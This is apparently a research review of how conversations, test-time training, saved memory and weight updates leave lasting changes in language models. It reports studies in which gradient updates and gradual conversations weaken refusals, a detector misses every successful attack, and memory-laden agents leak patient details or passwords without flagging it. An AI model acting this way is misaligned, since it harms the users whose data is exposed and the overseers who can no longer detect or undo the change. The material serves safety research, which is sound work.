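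Removing a passage from a conversation is hard because, as *When Thoughts Become Memory* explains, every later cache entry already contains information from it. Blocking attention to the passage leaves that information in place, so the system has to recompute all the later entries from the remaining text. Even then, that text still includes any replies the model wrote under the passage's influence, such as a bad plan that a malicious document led an agent to write.

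### No path into the slow weights

At a synapse, the calcium that starts a brief change can also start the process that makes it last. A language model in ordinary use has no such process, so jailbreaks and corrections, however many there are, have no lasting effect on its refusals unless someone retrains it.

A conversation changes the slow weights only if someone trains on the transcript, and that training can reverse the conversation's effect. A developer can use a successful jailbreak as an example of what to refuse, so a conversation that temporarily weakened refusal strengthens it in the next version. If developers select transcripts carelessly, training could instead reinforce behaviour that appeared only because a user had pushed the model into it.

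Long practice in a role doesn't become a habit either. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines persistent AI agents that lost an assigned identity once the system prompt stopped stating it. The identity lapsed on the second turn, even with 15 turns of earlier conversation in the history. Like the fading of the student persona, this is hard to explain if examples simply add up. An assigned safety role could lapse as easily as a harmful persona.

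Irie and Gershman suggest another parallel, in which training the slow weights corresponds to evolution and changes in the fast weights correspond to learning within a lifetime. A trained refusal would then resemble an instinct. We would also expect no path from fast weights to slow weights, because what an animal learns doesn't rewrite its genes. But an animal's learning can last for years, while a conversation's effects end with the context, so this parallel still has no counterpart to long-term memory.

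Ordinary attention also lacks a separate system like the brain's neuromodulators. Gated models do control how strongly each token registers, but they compute the gate from the text. Whoever writes the text, whether the developer or a stranger sending an email, therefore influences how strongly it registers.

### Systems that keep the change

Clearing the conversation is a reliable remedy only when nothing else has changed, and several newer designs also keep changes outside the conversation.

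| What has changed | Does clearing the conversation undo it? | What does undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stored keys and values | Yes | Clearing is enough |
| Recurrent matrix that the system saves | No | Resetting the matrix |
| Weights that train during use | No | Restoring the original weights |
| Saved notes about earlier sessions | No | Deleting the notes and any summaries made from them |
| Context that someone has trained into the weights | No | Returning to an earlier copy of the weights |

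A recurrent model's matrix has a fixed size, so it is easy to save at the end of one session and load at the start of the next. An operator who kept the matrix but not the transcript would have no readable record of what had shaped it. Removing a single passage would also be difficult, because the matrix mixes together everything written to it, and under the delta rule each write depends on what was there before. The safe options are to replay the text without the passage or to start again from an empty matrix. No one appears to have published a safety test of a language model that carries its matrix from one user's session to the next.

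In test-time training, a model takes a few gradient steps on the request or on related examples, answers with the changed weights, and then normally discards the change. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, tried this with 50 harmful requests and measured how often at least one of ten answers was harmful. When the models trained only on the plain wording of the request, the average rose from 4 to 17 percent. Two larger models hardly changed, with Llama 3 70B staying between 4 and 8 percent and Qwen3 32B never exceeding 2 percent. More training did not always make the results worse. Qwen3 8B went from 0 to 16 percent after one step but was back at 2 percent after five. When an attacker could also supply training material, the average reached 95 percent.

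The models had the same request in their context whether or not they were also trained on it. Most refusals stayed intact when the request was only in context, but a few gradient steps on it weakened refusals in the smaller models. The same text can therefore have different effects as context and as training data, which is further evidence against treating a prompt as a temporary round of fine-tuning.

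Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, studied a service that keeps such updates for a whole conversation. They gave four open models 100 conversations that each moved gradually towards a harmful request. After every message but the last, the service trained a small add-on set of weights on that message. The updates raised the rate of harmful answers by an average of 13 percentage points on one try and 22 points over ten, compared with fixed weights on the same messages. Most of the increase disappeared when the service trained on unrelated or harmless text instead, so the content of the updates mattered more than updating itself.

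Feng and colleagues also separated the effects of the weights and the conversation for Qwen3-8B. The table gives the percentage of final requests for which the model gave at least one harmful answer in ten tries.

| Conversation in the context | Original weights | Updated weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 35 |
| From the session without updates | 67 | 71 |
| From the session with updates | 80 | 85 |

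Most of the danger came from the conversation, but after it was cleared, the model with updated weights still gave harmful answers to 35 percent of the requests instead of 5 percent. When the weights were restored but the conversation was kept, the rate was 80 percent, compared with 67 percent for a session that never had updates. The user's messages were the same in both sessions, so the extra risk probably came from replies that the altered model had written. A full reset therefore has to remove both the weight updates and the conversation.

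The updates had a narrow lasting effect. With no conversation in the context and a single try, they raised compliance with the session's own final request from 1 to 8 percent, but compliance with the other 99 requests only to 2.1 percent. This makes the change hard to detect with a general test. A detector proposed by Antonelli and colleagues, which checks whether an update makes a fixed set of harmful texts more likely, missed all 73 successful attacks on Qwen3-8B. A filter that read the incoming messages flagged every conversation before the final request. In the service that Feng and colleagues modelled, the updates end with the session, but an operator who kept them longer would need a way to find out what they had changed.

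Saved notes don't change the model's weights. An agent writes a note and a later session reads it back into the context, so the mechanism is ordinary in-context learning, with information carried over between sessions. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that memory can turn a temporary failure into a lasting one, and recommends separate controls on writing, keeping, retrieving and deleting memories.

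Harm can build up even when nobody attacks the memory. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave office assistants a growing store of routine records and emails, then tested them at intervals with the same requests. They counted a violation, such as putting one patient's details into a reply to another patient, only if the assistant behaved safely without the memory. In designs that searched widely through old material, violation rates rose to between 30 and 50 percent on the two artificial sets of records. In a design that kept only recent material, the rate mostly stayed between 10 and 20 percent. They chose requests that had caused trouble in a pilot, so these rates don't describe everyday use.

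Shuffling the stored material left the upward trend largely in place, although the order of examples matters a lot in many-shot jailbreaks. Retrieval may explain the difference, since a search can return an old note as easily as a new one.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested coding agents that keep their notes in plain files. One of each agent's notes described a workflow that would expose passwords or keys. The researchers then added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, routine notes. Violations rose in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent flagged the problem. GPT-5.4 exposed secrets in two of 20 tests on one platform and six of 20 on another. The extra notes may have drawn attention away from safety instructions or made handling passwords seem routine, since many of the notes concerned configurations and services. The test can't separate these explanations.

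Even harmless personal facts can change what an agent does. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories of such facts, such as a user's habit of skimming novels, and then an unrelated professional task. An agent that remembered this habit might choose a quick check of a large product catalogue when the job needed a thorough one. Across eight models, these memories shifted 38 to 83 percent of the critical settings towards worse values, compared with 5 to 12 percent for neutral memories. The researchers refined the scenarios to produce the largest effect they could, so the figures are for worst cases.

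Part of the problem arises when a system saves a memory. Dabas and colleagues found that memory software often removed the personal context from a preference and stored it as a general instruction, so the model could not tell that the preference was about novels. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related risk, in which repeated summarising gradually changes how strong a stored preference appears. It also describes goal drift caused by biases that build up in memory. An agent with such a memory would start each new session with the drift already in place.

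Unlike saved notes, a context trained into the weights cannot be read directly. *Towards Evolving Context Parameterization for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a test in which the model receives only a question and must get everything it knows about the context from a change in its parameters. The context keeps changing, so each update has to add new information without damaging what is still true. A later, unrelated update could damage an instruction stored this way, much as new learning can disturb old memories that share the same synapses.

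*Cortex* (2026) applies the idea to behaviour as well as facts. It writes a persona instruction for power-seeking or psychopathy into the weights, removes the instruction and tests whether the tendency remains. A tendency that remains has become a disposition in the slow weights. Further training might suppress it, but according to *Cortex*, a model that stops giving the stored answers may still have the knowledge in its parameters. An operator who wants the option of undoing such a change has to keep a copy of the weights from before it.
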